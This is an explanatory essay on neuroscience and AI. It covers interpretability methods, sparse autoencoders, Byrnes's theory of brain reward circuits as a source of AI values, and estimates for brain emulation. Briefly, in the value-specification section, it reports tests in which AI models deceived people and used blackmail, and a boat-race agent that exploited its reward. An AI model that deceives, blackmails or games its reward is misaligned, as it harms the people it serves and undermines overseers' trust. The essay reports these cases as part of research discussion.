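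A good match between two systems is weaker evidence that they work alike than it seems. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, adjusted 20 vision models to predict which of three images people would pick as the odd one out. They then had one model at a time produce artificial answers, made these as variable as human answers, and tested whether a fresh comparison of all 20 models could identify the source. Even with millions of answers, the comparison identified the right model less than 80 per cent of the time, though guessing would have succeeded only 5 per cent of the time. Much of the error came from the adjustment, which changed how the models related the images to one another. Comparisons without adjustment avoid this problem but usually predict people's answers less well.

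### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Nobody fully understands how a brain works, so it is hard to check whether neuroscientists' methods give the right answers. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, from the MOS 6502 family of processors that ran the Apple I and early Atari games. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, mapped its wiring and written a simulation that tracked all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

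A successful analysis would have uncovered the chip's organisation, including the registers that store numbers and the circuits that add them. The table shows what standard methods found instead. Granger causality tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another, and dimensionality reduction summarises the activity of many units as a few patterns.

| Method | Result on the chip | What engineers know |
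|---|---|---|
| Wiring analysis | Several "types" of transistor | All are physically the same type |
| Lesions | 186 transistors that were each necessary for only one game | They perform simple operations that have nothing to do with a particular game |
| Tuning curves | Some transistors strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel | The examples shown are not directly related to pixel brightness |
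| Average activity of regions | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality | Some correct influences between parts | It missed others, such as the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall |
| Dimensionality reduction | Patterns that followed the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip computes |

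The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, so a shortage of data was not the problem. Jonas and Kording concluded that more data would not be enough to understand the brain either. They thought better experiments would have helped, especially if they could have controlled exactly which instructions the chip ran. Knowing what to look for would also have helped, since someone who suspects that a chip contains adders can search for them. This supports Gershman's argument that we need a theory before data can reveal a principle.

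The test may have been unfair in some ways. Jonas and Kording recorded only the first ten seconds of each game, and nobody was playing. In their lesion test, they checked only whether the game drew its first picture. Brains can also often compensate for damage, whereas removing any one of 1,560 transistors from the chip stopped all three games. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a brain divides into a hierarchy of modules as a chip does. If it doesn't, a method's failure to find modules in a chip is weaker evidence about its value for brains.

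### What full access to AI models adds

Researchers can record and alter every part of an AI model, as they can with the simulated chip. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes this level of access and control as "simply not possible in biological systems". The microprocessor study shows that access alone does not produce understanding. An interpretability researcher who ablates a unit and sees one skill disappear could be wrong to conclude that the unit is dedicated to that skill, just as it would be wrong to conclude that a transistor is dedicated to Donkey Kong.

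Altering a model can also mislead researchers in subtler ways. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues published in 2024. Researchers often copy part of a model's activity on one input into its processing of another and check whether the answer changes. Makelov and colleagues showed that the copied activity can combine a part that tracks a concept but doesn't affect the output with a part that affects the output but is normally dormant. The answer then changes as predicted, but through a route the model doesn't normally use.

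Interpretability researchers can at least run the better experiments that Jonas and Kording wanted, because they can choose any input, repeat it exactly and change individual weights. Jonas and Kording also discuss a demanding standard for understanding part of a system, which is the ability to replace it with a synthetic component that does the same job. Olah's 2021 essay cites a case that comes close, in which Nick Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt a large piece of a vision network from scratch and spliced it into the original. This is much stronger evidence of understanding than a tuning curve. The piece detected curves, though, which is an unusually well-defined task compared with most of what a language model does.

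Neuroscientists' most useful contribution may be their experience with such mistakes. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) argues that people debating interpretability had mostly overlooked cognitive neuroscience's extensive earlier work on similar problems.

### How well sparse autoencoders work

Researchers have been finding such problems in sparse autoencoders. In their October 2026 survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish several claims that are easy to confuse. A feature might have a sensible label, be useful for some task, or be something the model uses in its computation, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

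Simpler methods have often done as well as sparse autoencoders, or better, on practical tasks. One benchmark tested ways to make the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answer in a chosen language. Adding the average difference in activity between languages scored 84.5, while doing the same with sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the features may not account for the whole gap. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders as a basis for classifying text and found that their apparent advantage shrank against better classifiers that used the model's ordinary activity.

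Other tests give reason to doubt that the features reflect anything the model has learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work that applied sparse autoencoders to untrained networks with random weights. In several settings, the features scored about as well on standard measures of interpretability as those from trained networks. The same sort of control made some connectome models look less impressive. In another experiment, researchers generated data from 128 known features. One type of autoencoder recovered 98.4 per cent of them when it could use 20 features at a time, but only 23.4 per cent when it could use 50, and nobody knows the right number for a real language model.

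In late 2026, researchers were still finding technical faults in sparse autoencoders. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concerns a few extremely large values that models produce internally. The title of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) suggests that the tests are also in dispute.

Sparse autoencoders still have a use despite these results. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends them for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. Simpler methods help less with this because a researcher has to name a concept before training a classifier to detect it. Sparse autoencoders could therefore help someone audit a model for unexpected aims, but the auditor would still need other evidence that a suspicious feature affects what the model does.

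### Methods going back to neuroscience

Neuroscientists have also begun to borrow methods from interpretability. AI researchers often start with random noise and adjust it until it strongly excites a chosen unit, which shows what the unit responds to. Neuroscientists can't easily do this with a living neuron, so they find the image that most excites a digital twin and show it to the animal. Olah points out that the image may contain details that excite the twin but aren't needed to excite the real neuron.

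Sparse coding began in research on the visual cortex, and sparse autoencoders are now being applied to models trained on recordings from it. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) added one to POYO+, a transformer trained on calcium imaging from 256 mice to infer what a mouse was seeing and doing. The autoencoder turned 64 internal values into 192 features, of which only 20 could be active at once. The features were easier to interpret than the original units. A typical feature responded to about 40 per cent of the combinations of direction and speed in a moving striped pattern, while a typical unit responded to 90 per cent. Switching off the features associated with one property of the stimulus made the model worse at identifying that property.

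Freeman and colleagues say the model kept its original performance, but its accuracy at identifying the pattern's direction and speed fell from about 45 per cent to just over 40. The features are also the transformer's, so further experiments would be needed to show whether the mouse's brain uses anything like them. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) instead matches features from vision models to human brain scans.

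Some AI researchers want neuroscientists to move into AI research. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of the Cosyne conference in Lisbon, describes a keynote in which Olah, by then at Anthropic, asked the audience to help explain language models. Olah argued that these models are easier to study than brains, so anyone who can't understand them probably can't understand a brain either. The audience applauded a hostile question. The neuroscientist agreed with Olah's argument but thought Olah had misjudged the audience, because many people interested in intelligence in general had already left for AI.

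### The role of large brain datasets

None of the main interpretability methods depended on the connectomes or very large recordings made since 2008. Tuning curves, lesions, sparse coding and concept cells all predate them. Representational similarity analysis dates from 2008, but an early and influential use of it compared human brain scans with recordings of a few hundred monkey neurons, made one neuron at a time, and used only 92 images. Rigotti's work on mixed selectivity came later and also used a few hundred neurons.

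The most plausible influence of newer brain recordings on interpretability is the shift from studying single units to studying patterns across many units. Neuroscientists made this shift during the 2010s, partly because large recordings helped persuade them it was necessary. Interpretability researchers made a similar shift in the early 2020s, when they turned to methods such as sparse autoencoders. But AI researchers had worked with distributed representations since the 1980s, and they had a direct reason to change because units in their own models responded to several unrelated features.

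Many of the newer neuroscience methods solve problems that interpretability researchers don't have, such as noisy recordings and unrecorded neurons. Others describe how the activity of a large population of neurons changes over time. These suit recurrent networks better than transformers, so they could become more useful if AI companies return to recurrent designs.

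## Reward circuits and the specification of human values

Interpretability research may one day reveal what an AI model is aiming at, but the model's designers still have to decide what it should aim at. People find it hard to write down their own values, which often conflict and depend on the situation. Some researchers therefore hope to find where human values come from in the brain and use the answer to design the rewards that train AI systems. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has developed this idea furthest. He thinks fairly simple inborn circuits deep in the brain calculate the rewards from which people learn to care about one another. If he is right, engineers could start from those circuits instead of listing everything people value.

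### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems according to whether a region learns its contents from scratch. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. It produces little useful output at birth and builds its model of the world from experience, much as an artificial network does during training. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify most of its circuits, which run reflexes, regulate the body and send the reward signals that shape the goals the learning subsystem acquires.

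This would explain how similar learning machinery can produce very different animals. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives the example of humans learning social deception while squirrels learn to bury nuts. Neuroscientists have closely studied how dopamine helps an animal learn from a reward. Byrnes is more interested in how the brain calculates the reward.

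Inborn circuits can respond to simple cues. A mouse's brainstem detects a dark shape growing overhead and makes the mouse run. But genes can't specify a detector for "a scientist I admire", and people still feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of one. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that the brain has a set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one signal in the steering subsystem from activity in the cortex. If the brainstem reacts to a scuttling spider with alarm, a Thought Assessor learns which patterns in the cortex go with that alarm. Later, hearing that there is a spider behind the sofa can set off the same reaction. Byrnes suggests that there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors.

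### How another person's distress could train compassion

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), which Byrnes revised as a preprint in May 2026, applies this account to compassion. Suppose Ana sees her friend Ben crying. The hypothesis has five steps:

1. Ana's brainstem detects a face or a voice and switches on a signal that she is thinking of another person.
2. This signal draws her attention to Ben and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own bodily sensations. Her cortex's model of feelings then settles on whatever best fits what she sees, which is distress.
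3. A Thought Assessor that learned to recognise distress from Ana's own bad moments responds to the pattern and signals displeasure.
4. Because the signal from step 1 is on, the steering subsystem treats this as Ben's displeasure and not Ana's.
5. The steering subsystem sends Ana a reward or a penalty that depends on whether it has Ben down as a friend or an enemy, and on how much the encounter matters to her.

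Byrnes presents the last step as a diagram, but a simple formula captures the idea:

*r* = *a* × *f* × *p*

Here *p* is how Ben seems to feel, from −1 for misery to 1 for delight. The friend-or-enemy setting *f* also runs from −1 to 1, and *a* is how important the encounter feels. If *a* = 1, *f* = 0.5 and *p* = −0.8, Ana receives a penalty of −0.4. If she comforts Ben and *p* rises to −0.2, the penalty shrinks to −0.1. This is better than her brain predicted, so she becomes more likely to comfort people again, and eventually she wants to comfort them for its own sake. If Ben were an enemy, with *f* = −0.5, his tears would give her a reward of 0.4.

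The same rule rewards Ana for looking away, because that brings the penalty to zero. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes lists other ways to escape it, such as seeing the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as not quite a person, or deciding that the sufferer is really fine. An engineer who copied only this circuit might therefore build a machine that avoids finding out about suffering. Byrnes thinks people often help anyway partly because they also want others to like and admire them. He traces this desire to the same circuit, which responds strongly when someone makes eye contact with Ana. That person is usually thinking about her at that moment, so she learns to want people to be pleased with her in particular.

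Much of this is still guesswork. Byrnes calls his accounts of specific social instincts "much more new and speculative" than the rest of the theory, and he doesn't know which neurons are involved. He cites experiments in which rats freed trapped companions, but only those they were friendly towards, and points out that a simpler mechanism could explain such behaviour, such as rats finding another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. A wiring map would help test the hypothesis, because researchers could find the brainstem's face detector, see which cells it connects to, and study those one by one.

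### Whether empathy needs its own circuit

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises without a special circuit. A brain has to predict rewards in situations it has never encountered, so it generalises from similar ones. "I am in pain" and "Ben is in pain" are similar, so some of the bad feeling attached to the first should carry over to the second. If he is right, there is less reason to look for an empathy circuit.

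Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that further learning would soon remove this spillover. A child who likes tofu may expect to like feta because it looks similar, but the first bite shows whether that is true. Ana's brain would likewise learn that Ben's lunch does not reduce her own hunger. One commenter objected that in very social animals, the welfare of others often predicts one's own. Byrnes answered that people readily drop childhood habits once their circumstances change, so a concern for others based on self-interest should fade too.

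Byrnes's argument is persuasive for a brain that never stops learning, but weaker for today's language models, whose weights stay fixed while they are in use. If some spillover remained at the end of training, nothing would correct it afterwards.

### The alignment case for connectomics

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes argues that better maps of the brain's wiring would help alignment much more than capability. The wiring of the cortex mostly reflects what one animal has learned. Mapping it is like copying the weights of a trained network, which gives only indirect evidence about the algorithm that set them. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits specified by genes, so a map of these regions would show much more of the brain's innate design.

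Byrnes wants researchers to understand these regions first. He fears that otherwise someone will work out how the cortex learns and build a powerful AI on the same principles before anyone knows how to make it care about people. He complains that nearly all neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. MICrONS gives some support to his view of the cortex, since its map has not produced a new learning algorithm for AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes most work towards emulation but cites Byrnes in making a possible exception for connectomics.

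A map of the steering subsystem could help developers make AI more capable, as well as align it. Byrnes expects advanced AI to need an innate drive for curiosity, and perhaps another that directs its attention to people and speech. He places both drives in the steering subsystem.

Byrnes suspects that human social drives differ even from those of chimpanzees, so the most useful data would come from human tissue. Researchers would also need to know which neuropeptides each cell releases and which receptors it has. Expansion microscopy could show some of this. They would then need further experiments to work out what the circuits do.

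Human data on this scale are a long way off. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that it was "not crazy to hope" for whole primate connectomes in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s. A software engineer from a connectomics laboratory at Princeton replied that even a whole mouse connectome within about a decade was somewhat optimistic. No whole mouse connectome exists yet, so a primate one this decade now looks very unlikely. The human hypothalamus alone would be easier to map than the whole brain, but at about four cubic centimetres it is still roughly eight times the size of a mouse brain.

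### Inferring the brain's loss functions

The 2024 roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* includes a broader version of this plan. Mineault and colleagues propose inferring the brain's reward functions and its loss functions, which are the quantities that its learning reduces. They argue that a loss function should be easier to transfer to a machine than wiring, because it describes a goal and doesn't depend on the hardware. Engineers could also leave out unwanted parts, such as aggression or a drive for power.

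One proposed way to find the brain's loss function is to train artificial networks on different tasks and see which network best matches brain recordings. That network's loss function would then be a candidate for the brain's own. So far this method has not been precise enough. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark that compares models with brains, vision models' scores on nine datasets had hardly changed in six years. In a study of people listening to English podcasts, a network trained to predict the next word matched their brain activity no better than one trained to translate German into English. A good match is therefore weak evidence of which loss function a brain uses.

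Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. Existing algorithms mostly handle small, simple environments and have to assume how rationally the animal acts. Mineault and colleagues suggest adding recordings of dopamine neurons. Rearranging the formula for the reward prediction error *δ* gives

*r* = *δ* + *V*(*s*) − *γV*(*s*′)

so researchers could calculate the reward *r* if they knew both the error and the animal's predictions *V*. Dopamine neurons differ in what they signal, however, and the rewards themselves keep changing. Water is rewarding only while an animal is thirsty, and the drives of a child differ from those of an adult.

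A third approach compares the reward circuits of different species. Marblestone and Payne's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* asks the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map the whole brains of five animals: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pairs), a territorial tree shrew, and a naked mole-rat (which lives in highly cooperative colonies). Circuits that differ between these animals might help explain their social instincts. But the species differ in many other ways, and one or two brains from each can't show what is typical. Adding the meadow vole, a close relative of the prairie vole that doesn't usually form lasting pairs, would make the comparison more informative.

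The budget is also very optimistic. It allows $30 million per brain, or about 43 cents per mouse neuron, compared with roughly $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish projects. The saving depends on Payne's organisation, E11 Bio, getting its barcoding method to work on whole brains.

### Why behaviour does not reveal the reward

Even perfect records of behaviour may fit more than one reward function. In an invented version of the rat experiment, a trapped companion squeals until another rat opens its door. One possible reward function gives the rescuer 5 points when the companion is free, and another gives it 5 points when the squealing stops. Opening the door subtracts 1 point for effort, and walking to a quiet room next door subtracts half a point.

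| Action | Reward for the companion's freedom | Reward for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Open the door | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Walk to the quiet room | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |

If the quiet room is closed, both rewards lead the rat to open the door, so we could not tell which one it has even after watching a million rescues. Once the room is open, a rat that wants its companion freed still opens the door, while a rat that wants silence goes there instead. An AI system that learned its reward from the rescues could make the wrong choice in the same way, and its designers might find out only after deploying it.

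Experimenters can rule out particular explanations by adding options like the quiet room, but they can't test every situation. Dopamine recordings might not help either, because the reward prediction errors could be identical if freedom and silence always come together. Wiring would provide a different kind of evidence by letting researchers trace the inputs to the reward circuit. An input directly from the auditory brainstem would suggest that silence is the reward, while one from a Thought Assessor that tracks the companion's feelings would suggest something more like compassion. Researchers would still need recordings and interventions to confirm what each input represents.

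### What the data have shown

The best large-scale evidence for two subsystems comes from cell atlases, which sort neurons by the genes they use. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review by Chen and Macosko, describes atlases of the whole mouse brain that identified thousands of cell types. Deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety, even though the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons. The cortex largely repeats the same types from one area to the next. Chen and Macosko argue that a learning system can grow by adding copies of standard parts, while a system of inborn drives needs special parts for each job.

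The atlases fit Byrnes's account, but the review is not an independent test of it, since Chen and Macosko credit him with inspiring the concept of the two subsystems. We also can't tell from a long list of cell types how many contribute to what an animal wants, because many may have nothing to do with reward. One of the review's examples is swallowing, for which the brainstem has to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing.

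Experiments on particular circuits provide more direct evidence. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mice are reunited, according to Asterisk. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a circuit that combines sexual drive with social contact to control mating. In people, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has produced despair and shame, according to Chen and Macosko. These experiments show that the regions can affect social behaviour and emotion, but they are far from showing how the regions contribute to a person's ideas of fairness or justice.

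Some findings suggest that simple on-off drives would be too crude a model. *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that groups of neurons in the hypothalamus can hold their activity at many different levels. This could represent how intense an aggressive or sexual state is and how long it lasts. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of their main learning centre. The fly's reward system therefore sends several teaching signals, whereas most reinforcement learning in AI uses a single number.

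Songbirds provide evidence that the brain learns part of its reward function. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it. Its dopamine neurons fire more when a note comes out better than expected and less when worse. Mineault and colleagues suggest that human rewards from money or art may work in a similar way. If so, even a complete map of the steering subsystem would leave out much of what people value, because those values would depend partly on what people had learned.

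No one has yet turned these findings into a reward function for training a prosocial AI. Marblestone and Payne write that neuroscientists have not mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal.

### Knowing values and being moved by them

Current language models get their values from other sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores as rewards for further training. Companies have also published methods based on written principles and automatic checks. None of these methods requires measuring a brain. Companies keep many training details private, but the advocates of reward-circuit research cited here don't give an example of a current model that uses it.

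Copying human drives would not remove the main weakness of these methods either, which is that a capable learner can exploit a flawed reward. Chen and Macosko describe an AI agent that was supposed to win a boat race but scored more points by circling to collect power-ups. They compare it to people who eat refined sugar, which satisfies an inborn drive without providing the nutrition that made the drive useful. A very capable AI would find many more ways to exploit its reward than a person can. Marblestone accepts that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to superintelligence.

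A more basic objection is that language models may not need a map of inborn drives, because they already have a detailed model of human values. Their training text contains arguments about fairness, apologies, court judgments and advice columns. A model can use this text to predict what people would consider cruel or kind in a new situation, which no circuit in the hypothalamus can do. Mapping inborn drives looks like a roundabout way to recover values that people have already written down.

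Byrnes replies that knowing what is right differs from wanting to do it. He gives the example of high-functioning sociopaths, who can answer questions about honour and justice correctly but aren't motivated by the answers. Marblestone and Payne make the same comparison, and worry that training a model's outward behaviour may leave its hidden goals unchanged. They point to tests in which models have deceived people and used blackmail. Ignorance of the norm against blackmail is unlikely to explain this behaviour.

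This reply shows that a model of human values is not enough, but it doesn't show that the missing motivation has to come from brain data, since developers can try to reward a model for acting on the concepts it already has. How much brain data could add also depends on what kind of AI people build. Marblestone concedes in Asterisk that if language models are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's theory has little relevance to AI safety. Byrnes expected in 2023 that language models would level off before they could transform the world. They have kept improving quickly, which makes his research less likely to matter for the first very powerful systems. It could still help developers design better rewards for any AI that learns by reinforcement.

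Byrnes has considered rewarding an AI for concepts such as helpfulness, and sees unusual cases as the main obstacle. It is unclear, for example, whether talking someone out of a false but comforting religion counts as helping. Inborn sympathy has a similar problem. In *Social drives 1* he notes that sympathy alone would favour slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink, if a perfect one existed. He thinks most people reject the idea because they also want approval, so an engineer who wanted human-like restraint would have to reproduce both drives and the balance between them.

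## Could brain emulation produce advanced AI?

Engineers who don't know which circuits in the brain matter could, in principle, copy all of them. A working emulation of a human brain would be an AI with human abilities. Building one would require a scan of a brain, the rules by which its neurons respond and change, and computers able to run the result, but not a theory of intelligence. The scan mostly requires money and engineering, and big enough computers may already exist, but the rules are largely unknown. Even optimistic forecasts put the first human emulation in the late 2040s, and AI built by other means is advancing much faster.

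### Levels of detail in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom based their roadmap on scale separation, the assumption that below some level of detail, the specifics don't affect how the brain works as a whole. A program that emulates an old games console relies on the same idea, reproducing what the console's chip does to each bit without simulating the voltages inside. If the brain has no such level, brain emulation is infeasible.

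The roadmap lists eleven possible levels. For most of them, it estimates the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time and the first year $1 million would buy it. The earlier date in each row of the table is based on the price trend of supercomputers, and the later one on that of ordinary computers.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year |
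|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels inside neurons | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 100 million | 10²⁷ | 2052–2100 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

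Most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap expected that level 4, 5 or 6 would be enough for brain emulation. With a budget of $1 billion, the dates come 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend and 19 years earlier on the other, so level 5 would become affordable between 2022 and 2049. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, emulating a human brain should be possible before mid-century.

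The slower trend, which implied that $1 billion would buy enough computing power for level 4 in 2023, has held up well. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second, so level 4 would take about 15,000 of them, or $450 million at $30,000 each. The supercomputer trend was much too fast, since it implied that $1 million would buy the same computing power in 2019.

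Computing power alone has not been enough to produce emulations, however. In 2008, the roadmap identified no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and the roundworm has only 300 neurons. Researchers still have no faithful worm emulation, mainly because they lack the data to set the model's parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that a highly predictive worm model would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist.

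Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, treated the arrival date as a race in which the slowest runner decides:

*T* = max(*T*_hardware, *T*_scanning, *T*_neuroscience)

Sandberg assumed that emulation would arrive once hardware, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. He drew a date for each at random from a range of plausible values and repeated this 100,000 times. Among the runs in which emulation arrived, it came by 2064 in half and before 2040 in only 2.4 per cent. Hardware was the last to be ready in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. Using a different set of computer prices moved the median arrival date only to 2059, but raised the share of runs in which hardware never became good enough from 20 to 51 per cent.

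Sandberg describes the inputs as largely his own guesses. He also capped the computing budget at $1 billion, which AI companies now far exceed, so neuroscience is more likely to be the last requirement to be met than his model implied. If it is, computers could already be plentiful when someone finds the missing rules, and people could run many emulations almost immediately.

### Estimates for fly, mouse and human

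Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, larval zebrafish and flies, where researchers can collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same animal. They could then find out which details a faithful model needs before anyone pays for a mouse. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, by their estimate. Schons, who led that project, gives these costs and dates:

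| Brain | Cost of the first convincing emulation | Date | Possible overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval zebrafish | About $100 million | 2029–2034 | Not given |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | 10 times the cost, 10 more years |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

With the full overrun, a human emulation would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and arrive in the 2090s. Schons calls his main figures optimistic, and the human budget of tens of billions looks especially so, because in the same essay he extrapolates a cost of about $100 billion for the first human connectome alone. Meeting that budget would require much cheaper scanning.

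In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, also put human brain emulation a few decades away. The article is about the 2025 report, which one of the institute's scientists co-wrote, so it isn't independent support.

Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, built from many individuals' data and without any one person's memories. This would be difficult because mammalian neurons don't match one to one between individuals, so researchers can't simply average two people's wiring. They could pool data on how each type of neuron behaves, but they would probably have to take the wiring from one person, or start with something like a newborn's brain and let it learn. If the emulation ran at five times human speed, an 18-year upbringing would take more than three and a half years.

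### Scanning a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. At $10 million each, the microscopes would cost $300 billion before upkeep.

Expansion microscopy could be far cheaper. At the speed of LICONN, the expansion method that has traced densely packed mouse neurons, one microscope running continuously would image 1.35 cubic millimetres a year. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging one would take nearly 900,000 microscope-years.

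A different light microscope, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times as many as LICONN's 17 million. If engineers could combine its speed with LICONN's resolution, the scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years. An ExA-SPIM costs $175,000 to $250,000, so the 16,000 needed to finish in a year would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion.

This estimate depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that engineers can build the combined instrument, but ExA-SPIM's best resolution so far is about 250 nanometres, more than ten times too coarse to trace every neuron. The second is that one pass over the tissue is enough. Researchers have labelled more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain by staining and imaging it repeatedly, but Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels. If each pass showed five labels, 200 labels would take 40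 passes, or 640,000 microscope-years.

Handling the tissue would be a large industrial job, because a human brain expanded 16-fold in each direction would become about five cubic metres of fragile gel. Moving the data looks easier. A one-year scan would produce about 600 terabits a second, or about 5 after compression, and Google has reported 13,000 terabits a second inside one data centre.

### How neurons respond and synapses change

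Neuroscientists understand the fastest processes best. Equations from 1952 describe how ion channels produce a spike, and other models describe changes in a synapse that last about a second. One of these, the Tsodyks–Markram model, gives each synapse a pool of resources that spikes use up and that then refills. If each spike uses half of what is left, two spikes in quick succession produce responses with strengths of 0.5 and 0.25.

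Changes that last for hours or years are much harder to model. A common starting point is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after:

Δ*w* = *A* e^(−Δ*t*/*τ*) if Δ*t* > 0
Δ*w* = −*A* e^(Δ*t*/*τ*) if Δ*t* < 0

Here Δ*w* is the change in the synapse's strength, and Δ*t* is the time from the sender's spike to the receiver's. If *A* is 0.01 and *τ* is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds raises or lowers the strength by about 0.006. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that simple versions of the rule miss the effects of bursts and firing rate. More elaborate rules fit more experiments, but nobody has shown that any of them works across a whole brain over months of ordinary life.

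Small errors in a learning rule can build up. A rule that made busy synapses 1 per cent too strong each day would make them 38 times too strong after a year, unless something corrected the error. Brains have mechanisms that keep activity stable, but modellers would have to reproduce those accurately as well. The effects of drugs also suggest that chemical changes can easily disrupt learning. A person on certain sedatives can hold a conversation and not remember it the next day.

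The obvious experiment would be to follow the same synapses and their molecules through days of learning. Researchers can watch some synapses in living animals, but the methods that show their wiring and molecules in full detail require dead tissue, so they provide only one snapshot. Electrodes can measure a synapse's strength directly, but only in a few cells at a time and usually for short periods.

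Leaving out long-term synaptic changes would make an emulation much simpler, but it could not form lasting memories. It could keep a phone number in mind while the relevant neurons stayed active, but would lose it once that activity faded. A language model's weights are also fixed while it is in use, but it can reread the earlier conversation in its input. An emulation with fixed synapses would have to keep notes, like a person with severe amnesia. It might still be useful for short tasks if its operators restarted it from the same state each time, but it could not learn a job or carry out a long research project from memory.

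Even for fast responses, recordings alone may not be enough, because many settings of a model can produce the same activity. Experimenters can narrow the options by switching neurons on and off. The fly's 140,000 neurons make about 20 billion possible pairs, but only about 0.01 per cent are connected, which leaves around two million to test. Testing that many is conceivable in a fly, but researchers can't switch individual neurons on and off this way in people.

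Human emulation would therefore depend on predicting how neurons behave from their structure and molecules. A 2021 study provides some encouraging evidence that this can work, finding that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. But a synapse's present strength doesn't show how it will change, and nobody knows how many experiments it would take to learn that. At $100 each, a million measurements would cost $100 million, and 100 million would cost $10 billion. The rules relating a neuron's structure and molecules to its behavior are probably similar from person to person, so researchers might have to pay for most of these measurements only once.

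### Running a human emulation

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have simulated 86 billion neurons. Their model, published in 2024, ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. It had 47.8 trillion synapses, less than a third of the estimated number in the human neocortex alone. The team inferred the wiring from brain scans. The simulation shows that a computer can handle that many simulated neurons, but not that the model works like a brain.

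According to Schons, a more realistic model needs about 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and 10¹⁹ operations a second. An H100 GPU holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model would take roughly 10,000 to 40,000 of them, and running it at that speed would take about 150,000.

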